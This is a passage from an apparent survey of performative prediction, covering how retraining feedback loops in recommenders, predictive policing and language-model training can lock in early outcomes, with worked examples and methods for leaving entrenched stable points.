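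*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the theorem to environments in which rewards and transitions are linear in D features. The new bound on λ grows with D instead of the number of situations, which may be enormous. For an ordinary finite table, it lowers the required penalty by a reported factor of S^(3/2)H³, about 32,000 in the example above. But the new theorem also limits how strongly the transitions may respond. In a table with ten situations and a discount factor of 0.9, that limit is about 0.00009 if the remaining constant is one. Above the limit, the new theorem gives no guarantee for any λ, whereas under the earlier theorem an operator can compensate for stronger feedback with a larger penalty.

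When the environment adapts slowly, guaranteeing convergence can require a larger penalty. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) let the new environment depend on the old one as well as on the policy. The penalty λ they need again grows as S^(5/2)H⁴. It is also proportional to 1/(1 − m), where m is how strongly the new environment depends on the old one, so m = 0.9 multiplies the penalty by ten. An operator who keeps each policy in place until the environment has adjusted may need a smaller penalty if the environment depends only weakly on the current policy. Rank and colleagues treat the smallest λ that guarantees convergence as a measure of how good a solution the operator can hope for.

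### The price in the two-item recommender

The two-item recommender is a policy with one situation and no future steps. With the penalty (λ/2)(q² + (1 − q)²) on the new share q, which is twice as strong as the earlier one for the same λ, retraining gives

q = 1/2 + (0.3p − 0.2)/λ,

cut off at 0 and 1. The slope is 0.3/λ, so the map contracts only if λ is above 0.3. "All A" remains stable as long as the formula gives at least 1 when p is 1, which holds for λ up to 0.2. Above 0.2 the second equilibrium is gone.

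| λ | Slope before the cut-off | Where retraining ends | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | all A or all B, depending on the start | 0.80 or 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | all B | 0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.86 | all B | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | one third A | 0.733 |
| 0.94 | 0.32 | 42% A | 0.71 |
| 7.2 | 0.04 | 49% A | 0.70 |

For λ between 0.2 and 0.3, retraining reaches "all B" from every start, although the map is not a contraction. From "all A" with λ = 0.25, A's share falls to 0.90, 0.78, 0.64, 0.46, 0.26, 0.01 and then zero. Up to λ = 0.4, the penalty removes lock-in without reducing the reward. At λ = 0.6, the only outcome is a one-third share for A, which gives a reward of 0.733, less than either outcome an operator could be locked into without the penalty.

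An operator who relied on the theorems would choose a much larger penalty than necessary. A penalty of 0.2 is enough to remove the second equilibrium here, but Mandal and colleagues' condition gives 7.2, and Mandal and Radanović's gives about 0.94. At 7.2, the recommender splits its recommendations almost evenly and earns 0.70.

The free range between 0.2 and 0.4 also depends on the figures. In the original example, the penalty pulls towards an even split, where B is ahead, and B is also the better item to end with. Suppose A's reward were 0.2 + 0.9p and B's 0.6 + 0.2(1 − p). B would still be ahead at an even split, but "all A" would give a reward of 1.1 and "all B" only 0.8. As λ rises, "all A" loses its stability first, at 0.5, and for λ between 0.5 and 0.6 every run ends at "all B". The penalty then removes the better equilibrium, the kind of loss Anagnostides and colleagues warn about.

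*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* uses an entropy penalty instead of a quadratic one. In the two-item recommender with its original figures, this kind of penalty keeps each share strictly between 0 and 1, and retraining follows an S-shaped curve in p. The curve levels off, which produces two equilibria without any share having to reach a limit. The equilibrium near "all A" disappears when λ exceeds about 0.064. At λ = 0.1, every run ends with about 2% of recommendations for A and an average reward of 0.89.

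### What an operator would have to measure

Hardt's calculation uses three successive models to estimate the strength of feedback as a single number. If the loop is not affine, that number applies only to the range those models cover. For Dong and colleagues' coin, forecasts that start at 0.98 give a feedback strength of 0.02, which looks negligible. Forecasts that start at 0.20 give about 2.0 and a stable point at 0.23, close to the repelling one. An operator who had seen only the forecasts near 0.98 would have no reason to suspect that feedback was so much stronger near 0.20.

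An operator would therefore have to repeat the measurement at models that are far apart, on the scale that the loss fits, to find out which regime a system is in. If the feedback is the same everywhere, the response is affine, and a second attracting point can arise only from limits such as caps on scores or shares. If the feedback is above one in the middle and falls towards the ends, the response may level off enough to create two attracting points. Drift complicates both cases because, as Hardt notes, successive models no longer isolate the feedback if the signal or the feedback changes between rounds.

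The sensitivity ε is even harder to establish, because it is a maximum over all pairs of models. Comparing any two deployments gives a lower bound on it, but no finite number of deployments can rule out a steeper response elsewhere. Mandal calls the corresponding conditions for policies "hard to verify" and says they can fail when other agents respond to the policy, because their best response often changes abruptly.

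Proving that a second stable point exists can take less. Suppose an operator's forecast has settled at 0.86 in the loop with m = 0.7 and c = 0.6. The operator deploys a forecast of 0.30 to a separate group and refits on that group's data alone. The new forecast is 0.289, which is further from 0.86 than the one deployed. If the response is continuous, the curve must cross the diagonal somewhere below 0.30, so a second stable point exists. A trial at 0.45 would have missed it, because the refit there gives 0.46, which is closer to 0.86. With many parameters, a move away from the present model proves much less, because later refits could still move back towards it. In either case, the trial model would have to stay in place long enough for the group to respond to it fully.

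## Whether early deployments and early data decide the outcome

When retraining has several attracting stable points, the first model can decide the outcome because it lies in the basin of one of them. Chance in a small early sample may also move the system into a different basin. Early deployments and data can matter even without a second attracting point. A system that collects records only about the options it favours may never collect the data that would correct its mistakes, and data from the first model may stay in the training set so long that the model's errors never fade.

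How often a first model lies in the wrong basin depends on how the operator chooses it. Hardt gives a case in which a random choice would almost never go wrong. When feedback is uneven, his proof for rescaled models requires that the first model not point too strongly away from quality. If the signal has strength 1 and the feedback on quality has strength 2, the cosine of the angle between the first model and quality must exceed −1/2. Fewer than one in a million models drawn at random in 100 dimensions fail this condition. But operators train their first model on whatever records exist, such as sales under an earlier system or clicks from a launch campaign, and those records may systematically favour one side.

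### Small samples near a threshold

In the two-item recommender without a penalty, retraining on exact averages leads to "all B" whenever A's share is below 2/3. Suppose that the share is 0.6. A's true average reward is then 0.68 and B's is 0.72, so the operator should switch to B. Now let the feedback consist of yes-or-no answers, and let the operator retrain after n recommendations, of which 60% were for A. The measured gap between B and A is 0.04 on average, and its variance is

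0.68 × 0.32/(0.6n) + 0.72 × 0.28/(0.4n) ≈ 0.867/n.

With 100 recommendations, the standard deviation of the measured gap is 0.093, more than twice the true gap. By the normal approximation, A looks better about one time in three. With 10,000 recommendations, the standard deviation falls to 0.0093, and A looks better about once in 100,000 attempts.

If A looks better, the operator recommends only A and is locked in at "all A". Even a later batch of a million recommendations would confirm this choice, even though the choice was based on a chance result among the first hundred.

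The sample an operator needs grows quickly near the threshold. To keep the risk of a wrong first step below 1%, the operator needs about 2,900 recommendations at a share of 0.6 and about 50,000 at 0.65, where the gap is only 0.01. A large platform that sets one share for all its users collects that many almost at once, so chance would matter only if the platform started very close to the threshold.

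Chance matters more when the operator fits a separate model to each user. If every user started at a share of 0.6 and the operator retrained each model on 100 recommendations, about a third of the users would end up with nothing but A, even though all users started with the same tastes and the same model. Someone who saw only the later records would probably conclude that there had been two groups of users with different tastes from the start.

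### Records only from where the system looks

Police discover crimes mainly where they patrol. If a program sends patrols wherever the records show the most crime, the records partly reflect the program's earlier decisions. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this loop with an urn model from probability theory. Patrols do not change the amount of crime in the model, so the feedback comes entirely from what the police observe.

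The model has one officer and two areas. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day someone draws a ball, returns it to the urn, and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

Suppose crime is equally common in both areas. The chance that the next ball added is red then equals the current share of red balls, so on average the share does not change. As the urn fills, each new ball changes the share less, and the share settles down. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that the final share is drawn at random from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With ten of each, the typical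 distance from an even split is 11 percentage points.

Large starting counts reduce the role of chance, but the old records then determine the outcome. In the simulations, two areas of Oakland start with 609 and 379 recorded incidents. Even if crime were equally common in both, the first area would receive 62% of patrols forever, give or take a few points. This is an example of the affine loop with feedback of exactly one and no stable signal, in which every model is stable.

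Unequal crime rates can produce a runaway loop without path dependence. If a visit uncovers a crime with probability 10% in one area and 11% in the other, the second area's share of patrols approaches 100% with certainty, whereas patrols in proportion to crime would give it 52%. The urn approaches this same extreme from every start that includes both colours.

Approaching that limit can take an extremely long time, however. On the average path, the ratio of black to red balls grows only as the tenth root of the number of red balls. Starting from ten balls of each colour, with one visit a day, the second area's share would take about 37 years to reach 60% and nearly nine billion years to reach 90%. Over any realistic period, the early counts would matter more than the small difference in crime rates.

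The feedback loop runs faster when the two areas' incident rates differ more and old records expire. In the Oakland simulation, the estimated rates are 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, and each ball in the urn, which represents a record, has a 1% chance of disappearing each round. Within 1,000 days, practically every patrol goes to the busier area, which should receive 56.7% of patrols to match its share of incidents.

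Crimes that residents report enter the records regardless of where the officer is, so they act as a stable signal. If crime is equally common in both areas, any positive weight on reports makes the urn approach an even split, whatever the starting counts. With the Oakland rates and equal weight on reported and discovered incidents, the busier area's share settles at about 60%. The starting counts no longer affect the long-run share, but the bias towards the busier area remains.

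As a correction, Ensign and colleagues also propose discarding each discovered crime with a probability equal to the share of patrols that its area receives. If x is area A's share, the officer visits A with probability x and the operator keeps a discovery there with probability 1 − x. The officer visits area B with probability 1 − x, and the operator keeps a discovery there with probability x. Discoveries from both areas therefore enter the urn at their true rates multiplied by the same factor, x(1 − x), and the urn's proportions converge to the true ones whatever its starting counts.

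They tested the same filter on PredPol, a commercial program that the Los Angeles police and other forces have used. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the unmodified program's forecasts fluctuated wildly, while the filtered program's forecasts varied around the correct ratio.

The correction works most slowly when patrols are most unevenly split, because the operator discards more of the discoveries. With equal crime rates, the operator discards 82% of discoveries at a 90:10 split and about 98% at 99:1. The correction also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate in every area they visit. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reporting is noisy and skewed, and that their remedies might not work if this assumption is false.

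A learner can keep a wrong ranking of its options even if it continues to sample all of them. Jehiel and Satpathy (2026), in *Learning to Choose with Categories*, imagine a diner, Alice, who keeps one running average of her enjoyment for Bordeaux and another for Chianti. A third of restaurants offer only Bordeaux, a third only Chianti, and a third both. In one version, the wine is worth 0 to her in restaurants that offer only one of the two. In restaurants that offer both, the Bordeaux is worth 2 and the Chianti 1.

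If Alice orders Bordeaux whenever she can, her average for Bordeaux is (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and her average for Chianti is 0. If she orders Chianti whenever she can, Chianti averages 1/2 and Bordeaux 0. Under either habit, the wine she favours has the higher average, so she has reason to continue, even though she still drinks both wines and the Chianti habit gives her half as much enjoyment. When her choices respond strongly enough to her averages, valuations close to those produced by either habit move towards them. Jehiel and Satpathy prove that each habit then has a positive probability of being the long-run outcome, whatever her initial opinions, so early luck can outweigh those opinions.

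The problem arises because Alice pools different wines under one label. If she kept a separate average for every wine, she would learn the true values. Choosing more randomly would also help, because in this example a preference for Chianti can sustain itself only if a difference of 0.1 between her two averages makes her at least about twice as likely to order the higher-rated wine. If the wines in single-category restaurants were worth 11/3 instead of 0, a category she neglected elsewhere would get a better average, so the feedback would correct itself and there would be only one long-run outcome. A recommender that scores whole genres instead of individual films pools its data in a similar way.

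### How long the first model's data linger

Operators often train new models on data that older models produced. Hardt calculates how long the first language model's errors persist under such retraining. In round t, a share s(t) of the training text is fresh text from a fixed source, and the current model generates the rest. With unlimited data, the best-fitting model matches this mixture exactly, so each round multiplies the difference between the model and the fresh source by 1 − s(t).

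The fraction of the initial error that remains is the product of these factors. It approaches zero exactly when some round uses only fresh text or the shares s(t) add up to infinity. A constant share of 1% is therefore enough, and so are the shrinking shares 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because their sum grows without limit. With these shrinking shares, the error after n rounds is 1/(n + 1) of its original size.

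Shares of 1/(t + 2)², starting from t = 0, shrink too fast. They are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and add up to only about 0.645. The remaining fraction of the error is

(3/4) × (8/9) × (15/16) × … = 1/2.

Half the initial error remains permanently, even though every round includes some fresh text. The fresh source is the only stable point of retraining in each round, but the model never reaches it.

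Many operators also keep old training data. Suppose that every round adds r units of fresh text and g units of generated text to a pool and removes nothing. Each round's fresh text then makes up a shrinking share of the pool, and the remaining error shrinks only in proportion to t^(−r/(r + g)). The table shows how much error is left, assuming the growing pool starts with as much data as one round adds.

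| Training data | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% fresh, older data discarded | 35% | 0.003% | practically none |
| 10% of additions fresh, everything kept | 81% | 66% | 52% |
| fresh shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 …, older data discarded | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% |

If an operator keeps all the data, the first model's error shrinks toward zero, but it would take about 15 billion rounds to fall to a tenth of its original size. Throughout the first thousand rounds, more of the error remains than under the schedule that never eliminates it. Discarding old data solves this problem but leaves smaller samples, which make a chance error near a threshold more likely.

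The same formula applies to the policing urn when crime is equally common in both areas and residents' reports receive a weight of 10%. Reports then make up 18% of new records, because they come from both areas every day while discoveries come from only one. The records would have to grow about 300,000-fold to shrink an early imbalance to a tenth of its size. So although the reports guarantee an even split eventually, the starting counts could matter for as long as the program is in use.

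Like Hardt's other results, this one requires that the stable signal not depend on earlier models. If people write the fresh text after years of reading those models' output, they could reintroduce some of the old influence even if the operator has discarded the old files.

### Users who remember

On a music platform, Farina and Perdomo point out, listeners' behaviour depends on the whole history of recommendations and not just the most recent ones. The basic distribution map has no memory and so cannot represent this. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace it with a transition map. If d is the old distribution of the data and the operator deploys θ, the new distribution is

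d′ = Tr(d; θ).

In one example, a fixed fraction of the population responds to the new model each round while the rest behave as before. In another, some groups hear about a new model later than others and keep responding to an old one.

The state of the system now consists of the model and its users. Two operators with identical models can reach different outcomes if their users have different histories, so a basin of attraction is a set of pairs, each made up of a model and a user population. A pair is stable when the users no longer change under the model and the model is the best one for them. Kehrenberg and colleagues treat this as a decision process in which the current distribution is the state and each deployment is an action. Chance errors can also persist after a model is replaced, because an error in one model alters the population that the next model learns from. *Performative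 Learning Theory* (2026) studies retraining on finite samples in this setting.

Memory can make feedback much stronger than its effect after one round suggests. Brown and colleagues give an example with squared error in which the next outcome is 1 + εy + εθ, where y is the current outcome and θ is the deployed forecast. Retraining every round sets θ equal to y, which multiplies the distance between two runs by 2ε, so retraining converges only if ε is below 1/2. The theorem for users without memory would guarantee convergence for any ε below 1. At ε = 0.6, retraining diverges. Raising the forecast by one unit raises the next outcome by only 0.6, but the effect builds up to 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5 if the operator leaves the forecast in place.

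A version of the contraction argument also works for general losses. If the transition map's output changes by at most ε per unit of change in either the model or the old data, one round of retraining multiplies the combined distance between two runs' models and populations by at most ε(1 + β/γ). When this factor is below one, all runs converge to the same stable pair of model and population, so the first model and the users' original state don't affect the final outcome.

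An operator could also wait for users to settle before each retraining. With ε = 0.4 in the example, each retraining reduces the distance between runs to 0.67 of its previous size if the operator waits, and to 0.8 if the operator retrains every round. Two rounds without waiting reduce it to 0.64, so waiting saves computation but not time. Waiting does not help when ε is above 1/2, because the users' full response is then too strong as well. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Zou and Ying, 2021) avoids the delay with an algorithm that estimates where the population would eventually settle. The algorithm is designed to find the model with the lowest long-run loss, which need not be stable.

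When there are two stable pairs, the pace of retraining can decide which one the system reaches. Suppose the rewards in the two-item recommender depend on what users have grown used to. Let h be A's share in that habit. In each round, h moves a tenth of the way towards A's current share of recommendations. A's reward is 0.5 + 0.3h and B's is 0.9 − 0.3h. Users start at h = 0.5, and a launch campaign recommends only A, except for just enough trials of B to measure its reward.

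After three rounds h is 0.64, still below the threshold of 2/3, so an operator who retrains then finds B ahead, switches to "all B" and stays there. After four rounds h is 0.67, so an operator who waits that long finds A ahead and keeps recommending it. The campaign and the users are the same in both cases, but retraining less often gives the first model's recommendations time to change the users' original tastes, which otherwise determine the outcome.

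The choice of training data can matter in the same way. Rank and colleagues study policies in gradually changing environments. They compare retraining after every deployment with two slower schedules that keep each policy in place for several rounds. One schedule trains only on the last round, and the other pools all the rounds but takes more data from later ones. In the launch example, an operator who pooled the first four rounds equally would see the rewards for an average h of 0.61 and switch to B, while one who used only the fourth round would stay with A.

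Rank and colleagues tested the three schedules in a simulated grid world, in which a second agent gradually adapts to the policy and overrides some of its moves. The pooled schedule settled fastest, whether the second agent adapted by 50% or by 15% per round. But the researchers measured each run's distance from its own final policies, so the experiment does not show whether runs that start differently end in the same place.

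Brown et al. and Rank et al. both assume that if one model stays in place long enough, its users reach a state that does not depend on their past. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, by Sarah Dean and Jamie Morgenstern, analyses a model of taste in which this assumption fails. A user's taste and each item are arrows of length one, and the user's liking for an item is the cosine of the angle between them. Seeing an item pushes the user's taste towards it if the user likes it and away from it if the user dislikes it, and the push is stronger when the feeling is stronger.

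If the platform keeps recommending the same item, each recommendation divides tan φ by 1 + η, where φ is the angle between the user's taste and the item, and η is the strength of the user's reaction. With η = 0.1, a user who starts at 80 degrees is within 10 degrees of the item after 37 recommendations, and their liking for it has risen from 0.17 to 0.99. A user who starts at 100 degrees dislikes the item slightly and, after seeing the same recommendations, ends up almost directly opposed to it.

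In this model, any item a user likes even a little becomes a nearly perfect match if the platform shows it often enough, so the first suitable item the platform settles on can determine what the user eventually likes. When the platform shows each user the nearest item in a limited catalogue, users who share a nearest item end up with the same taste, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

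They also show how a platform can avoid steering its users. Suppose the catalogue has no item that matches a user's taste exactly, but has one 30 degrees to the left and another 30 degrees to the right. Always recommending the same one would shift the taste by 30 degrees. Choosing between them at random with equal probability keeps the long-run taste close to where it began, provided the user's reactions weaken over time. To choose the right probabilities, the platform has to know the original taste, but each recommendation it makes to learn that taste also changes it.

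Users' lives outside the platform may weaken the influence of early recommendations. *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021) models each user as having a level of interest in every item. The level rises a little when the user responds to a recommended item and falls a little when the user ignores it. Interest in the favoured items still grows without limit when random noise that averages to zero is added. But if users occasionally lose interest and start again from a fresh random level, their interest stays bounded.

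If complete resets occur with probability q per step and the average change is 0.005, expected interest is at most 0.005(1/q − 1). This limit is about 5 (a response rate of 99%) with one reset in 1,000 steps, and about 0.5 (62%) with one in 100. A complete reset is like fresh text for a language model, because the new level of interest does not depend on earlier recommendations. Khritankov and Pilkevich tested these results only in simulations and left estimating q from real users' behaviour to later work.

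## Whether an entrenched stable point can be left

Once plain retraining has reached an attracting stable point, it cannot undo the early accident that led there, because small disturbances die out. Suppose the two-item recommender, without a penalty, has settled at "all A" and A's share then slips to 0.9. The measured rewards are 0.77 for A and 0.63 for B, so the next refit sends the share back to 1. Retraining reaches the better outcome, "all B", only from shares of A below 2/3, and nothing in the update rule moves the share from "all A" to that range. To leave "all A", an operator needs a change in outside conditions, a long trial of a distant option, a training method that accounts for the model's own influence, or an update rule under which "all A" is no longer stable.

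### A temporary push

Item B's reward has so far been 0.6 + 0.3(1 − p), where 0.6 is its base appeal. If the base appeal is instead a variable b, the reward becomes b + 0.3(1 − p). At "all A", A earns 0.8 and a few trial recommendations of B would earn b, so the operator stays there as long as b is below 0.8. At "all B", B earns b + 0.3 and A would earn 0.5, so the operator stays there as long as b is above 0.2. Both outcomes are therefore stable when b is between 0.2 and 0.8.

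Suppose the operator is at "all A" and a promotion raises b from 0.6 to 0.85. At the next refit, B is ahead and gets every recommendation. When the promotion ends, b returns to 0.6, but B now earns 0.9 against 0.5 for A, so the operator keeps recommending B. To bring A back, b would have to fall below 0.2. This is hysteresis, because at b = 0.6 the item people see depends on whether b was last above 0.8 or below 0.2. The gap between these thresholds is 0.6, twice the strength of the feedback, so the stronger the feedback, the larger the change in b needed to switch items.

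A push also has to last long enough. One round is enough if the operator refits completely, but an operator who changes the share by at most five percentage points per round needs seven rounds to bring it down to 0.65. If the promotion ends after six, the share is 0.70 and retraining returns to "all A".

A push that barely exceeds the threshold for removing a stable point may have to last much longer than a stronger one. In the earlier forecasting loop, 70% of people respond to the forecast and the outcome for the rest is 1 with probability c. With c = 0.6, retraining settles at 0.25 or 0.86, and a repelling forecast of 0.42 separates the two. The lower stable point disappears when c exceeds about 0.645. Starting from 0.25, the forecast passes 0.42 in five rounds if c rises to 0.75, but needs 44 rounds if c rises only to 0.65, because the curve is then so close to the diagonal that the forecast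 moves by less than 0.002 in some rounds. If c returns to 0.6 before the forecast passes 0.42, the forecast falls back to 0.25. Once the forecast has reached the upper stable point, it stays there until c drops below about 0.355.

The operator could also change the model instead of the conditions, by deploying "all B". Users in the basic model have no memory, so this would earn 0.9 from the first round, with no loss during the switch. The only obstacle would be that the data collected at "all A" give the operator no reason to try it.

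### Trials, and tastes that take time to change

Exploration, which means deliberately showing options that look worse, works well when the problem is missing data. Suppose users' tastes are fixed, A's true average reward is 0.8 and B's is 0.9, but the operator neglects B because its average reward in a small early sample was 0.6. With yes-or-no feedback, 100 trials of B estimate its average reward with a standard error of 0.03, enough to show that B is better. An operator who gives B 5% of recommendations gets these trials in about 2,000 recommendations.

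Trials of B achieve much less when its low measured reward is accurate and comes from users' habits. In the recommender with memory, the habit h moves a tenth of the way towards A's current share in each round, A earns 0.5 + 0.3h, and B earns 0.9 − 0.3h. After a long period of "all A", h is 1. If every user now receives B in 5% of recommendations, h settles at 0.95 and A remains well ahead. More trials at this rate would measure both rewards more precisely without changing their order. B overtakes A only if the operator gives it more than a third of recommendations for long enough.

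The quickest way to leave A is to show only B. In the first four rounds B earns 0.60, 0.63, 0.66 and 0.68, while staying with A would have earned 0.80 each time. After the fourth round h is 0.656, just below the threshold of 2/3, so a refit selects B and retraining continues the switch without further intervention. If the operator stops after three rounds, h is 0.729 and a refit restores A. The failed attempt reduces total reward by about 1.3, partly because A earns less than before until the old habit has recovered.

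In round n of the switch, B earns 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. Compared with staying at "all A", the total gain after n rounds is therefore

0.1n − 3(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

This falls to −0.96 after 11 rounds and becomes positive after about 29. An operator that looks only 20 rounds ahead would stay with A even if it knew all these numbers. An operator that plans indefinitely but discounts later rewards would gain from switching only if its discount factor is above 20/21, or about 0.952.

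The operator could limit the loss of reward by showing only B to a test group of 1% of users and leaving everyone else with A, provided that each user's taste depends only on what that user sees. But B's reward in the test group does not exceed 0.8 until the twelfth round. In a shorter test, B would look worse, and a larger sample would only increase confidence in that wrong conclusion.

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* models tastes as directions, and in this model showing the neglected item can even make the return harder. Suppose a user's taste has come to match item A exactly, and item B lies 120 degrees away. The user dislikes B, so each recommendation of B strengthens the dislike. The system can instead start with an item halfway between them, at 60 degrees. With a reaction strength of 0.1, twelve recommendations of this item bring the user's taste to within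 89 degrees of B, which turns the dislike into a slight liking. From then on, recommending B draws the user towards it. If the catalogue has no suitable item in between, repeated exposure to B will not make the user like it.

### Methods that account for the model's influence

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of research on performative prediction, sorts training methods by whether they are designed to find a stable point or the performative optimum. Methods designed to find the optimum can give an operator a reason to leave a stable point, because they evaluate each model on the data its deployment would produce. Those data are hard to estimate without deploying every model.

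Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method for data that shift in proportion to the deployed model θ. Every example has the form z₀ + μθ, where z₀ does not depend on θ and μ is an unknown matrix. In the first stage, the operator deploys n randomly drawn models, records an example under each, and estimates μ by least squares. The operator then deploys the zero model to collect n values of z₀. In the second stage, which is offline, the operator adds the estimated shift for each candidate θ to the stored values of z₀ to approximate the data θ would produce, then picks the candidate with the lowest loss on its own approximated data.

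This method easily leaves the stable point in the example where every data point equals 0.75θ and retraining converges to zero, the worst model. A few trials reveal the factor 0.75, and the operator can then compute the loss, −0.25θ², and choose a model at one end of the permitted range. For smooth and strongly convex losses, and examples with about as many dimensions as the model, Miller and colleagues show that the number of examples required grows as d/Δ, where d is the number of parameters and Δ the tolerated excess loss. General methods that only compare the losses of deployed models need about d²/Δ². With 100 parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, that is 10,000 examples against 100 million, ignoring constant factors. However, the first stage exposes real users to randomly chosen models.

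The method can fail if the response is curved and the trials cover too little of it. In the forecasting loop, an operator at 0.25 is locked in, with a squared error of 0.1875 compared with 0.12 at the upper stable point. If the operator tries only forecasts close to 0.25, a line with a slope of 0.67 fits the results well but leads to a forecast of 0, where the squared error is 0.18 and from which retraining returns to 0.25. If the trials are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a straight line fits less well but leads to a better forecast of 1, where the squared error is 0.12 and from which retraining settles at 0.86.

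*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) presents performative gradient descent, which changes the model in small steps. Ordinary gradient steps use only u, the slope of the loss with the data held fixed. Performative gradient descent also estimates v, the slope due to the movement of the data. It assumes that the operator knows the general form of the data, for instance a normal distribution with a fixed spread and a mean that depends on the model in an unknown way. The operator estimates the mean under each of its last few models and uses the differences to estimate how the mean changes with the model.

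For example, suppose a seller faces demand of 10 − θ at price θ and can charge at most 8. A refit treats the latest demand as fixed, so it always chooses the highest price, which brings in 8 × 2 = 16. A price of 5 would bring in 25. At a price of 8, raising the price by one unit adds 2 to revenue if demand stays the same, but the fall in demand takes away 8. A seller who counts both effects cuts the price until it reaches 5. In a simulation with five goods, Izzo and colleagues found that complete refits kept every price at the maximum, while their method reached prices that earned more.

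The seller must then keep using the new method. At a price of 5, demand is positive, so one ordinary refit would raise the price back to 8. An exit lasts under ordinary retraining only if it ends in the basin of a better stable point, as it does in the two-item recommender.

Performative gradient descent has practical limits too. It needs at least as many past models as there are parameters, so with 10,000 parameters and weekly deployment, collecting them would take 192 years. It also starts with ordinary gradient steps, which hardly move a model that is already at a stable point, so an operator would have to vary the model deliberately to estimate v. The convergence theorem guarantees only that the method gets close to a point where the slope of the performative risk is zero. Izzo and colleagues assume that the risk is convex, which makes such a point optimal, but if the risk has several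 valleys, the point may be at the bottom of one that isn't the deepest.

### When looking ahead makes the trap deeper

In the two-item recommender, accounting for the feedback in small steps makes "all A" harder to leave. When A's share is 0.62, the measured rewards are 0.686 for A and 0.714 for B, so ordinary retraining moves towards B. But raising A's share also makes A more popular and B less so. Since more people see A than B, this change in popularity raises the average reward by 0.072 per unit of share, which outweighs the 0.028 by which A's reward falls short of B's. An operator who accounts for the feedback therefore moves towards A, and does so from any share above 0.583.

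The size of the push needed to get out differs accordingly:

| How the operator chooses | Leaves "all A" when b rises above | Leaves "all B" when b falls below |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the long-run rewards of both extremes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retrains and ignores the feedback | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Accounts for the feedback in small steps | 1.1 | −0.1 |

With b at 0.6, only the operator in the first row leaves "all A" without a push. The operator in the last row needs a push of more than 0.5, compared with 0.2 for ordinary retraining. This operator knows how users respond, but every small step from "all A" towards B lowers the average reward, which exceeds its starting value of 0.8 only once A's share falls below 1/6. Dong and colleagues call the region around each local minimum of the performative risk an echo chamber, which fits this operator's position.

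Small steps are enough if the performative risk is convex, because every local minimum of a convex risk is also a global minimum. Miller and colleagues prove that the risk is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β) and the response satisfies a condition they call mixture dominance. This condition requires that the loss of any fixed model on data from an intermediate deployment be no higher than the corresponding average of its losses on data from the deployments on either side. The limit on ε is half the limit for convergent retraining, so the theorem covers only loops that already have a single stable point.

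But for some families of responses, the risk is convex no matter how strongly the data react. In one example, the outcome always averages what the model θ predicts, and its spread grows in proportion to θ. Every model is stable, so ordinary retraining never changes the model. But the loss is proportional to θ², so small steps downhill lead to the optimum at zero.

Zhao (2022), in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions*, points out that convexity of the performative risk is hard to verify, and replaces it with weaker conditions that still imply that the downhill direction leads towards the optimum from every model. These conditions make it easier to show that no trap exists, but they don't help an operator who is already in one.

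### Searching the whole range

To compare distant models without assuming convexity, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, adapt methods for bandit problems, in which a learner has to find the best of several options by trying them. An operator learns more from a deployment than the deployed model's own loss, because it can calculate how every other model would have done on the same data. Deploying another model θ′ would change those data, but only by a limited amount. If PR(θ′) is the loss of θ′ on the data it produces itself, then

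|PR(θ′) − E[ℓ(z; θ′)]| ≤ L_z ε ‖θ − θ′‖, with z drawn from D(θ),

where θ is the model already deployed and L_z limits how fast the loss changes with the example. This gives the operator a best and a worst case for every untried model. It can discard any model whose best case is worse than another's worst case. The algorithm repeats this with finer and finer grids on the models that remain.

In the two-item recommender, let the operator know only that neither item's reward changes by more than 0.3 per unit of share. At "all A" it observes rewards of 0.8 and 0.6. If it switched to "all B", the reward could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, so it can't rule B out and has to try it. At "all B" it observes 0.9 for B and 0.5 for A. Any share q for A would then earn at most

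0.5q + 0.9(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.9 − 0.1q,

which is below 0.9 for every positive q. Two deployments are enough to prove that "all B" is the best choice.

The operator has to set the limit on the response in advance, and a value that is too low can be worse than none. If the operator assumed a limit of 0.1, the best case for "all B" would be 0.7. The operator would then reject the better outcome without trying it and stay at "all A", with an apparent proof that this was right. Any assumed limit below 0.2 has this effect.

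With many parameters, the search takes a very large number of deployments. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that after T deployments the final model's excess loss shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(d+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is a dimension that can be as large as the number of parameters but is smaller when few models are close to optimal. If d is 10, halving the excess loss takes 4,096 times as many deployments. Zhao considers the need to explore the whole parameter space a significant drawback and says such exploration is often infeasible in practice.

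For policies, Ziyi Chen and Heng Huang give a method with a guarantee in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*. The operator deploys pairs of slightly altered versions of its policy, with opposite random changes, and uses the differences in reward to estimate which changes raise it. It then shifts some probability in each situation towards the most promising action, while keeping every action's probability above a fixed minimum. Finding a policy within a tolerance τ of the optimum takes on the order of τ⁻⁴ policy evaluations, or about 100 million for a tolerance of 0.01, before constants and logarithms.

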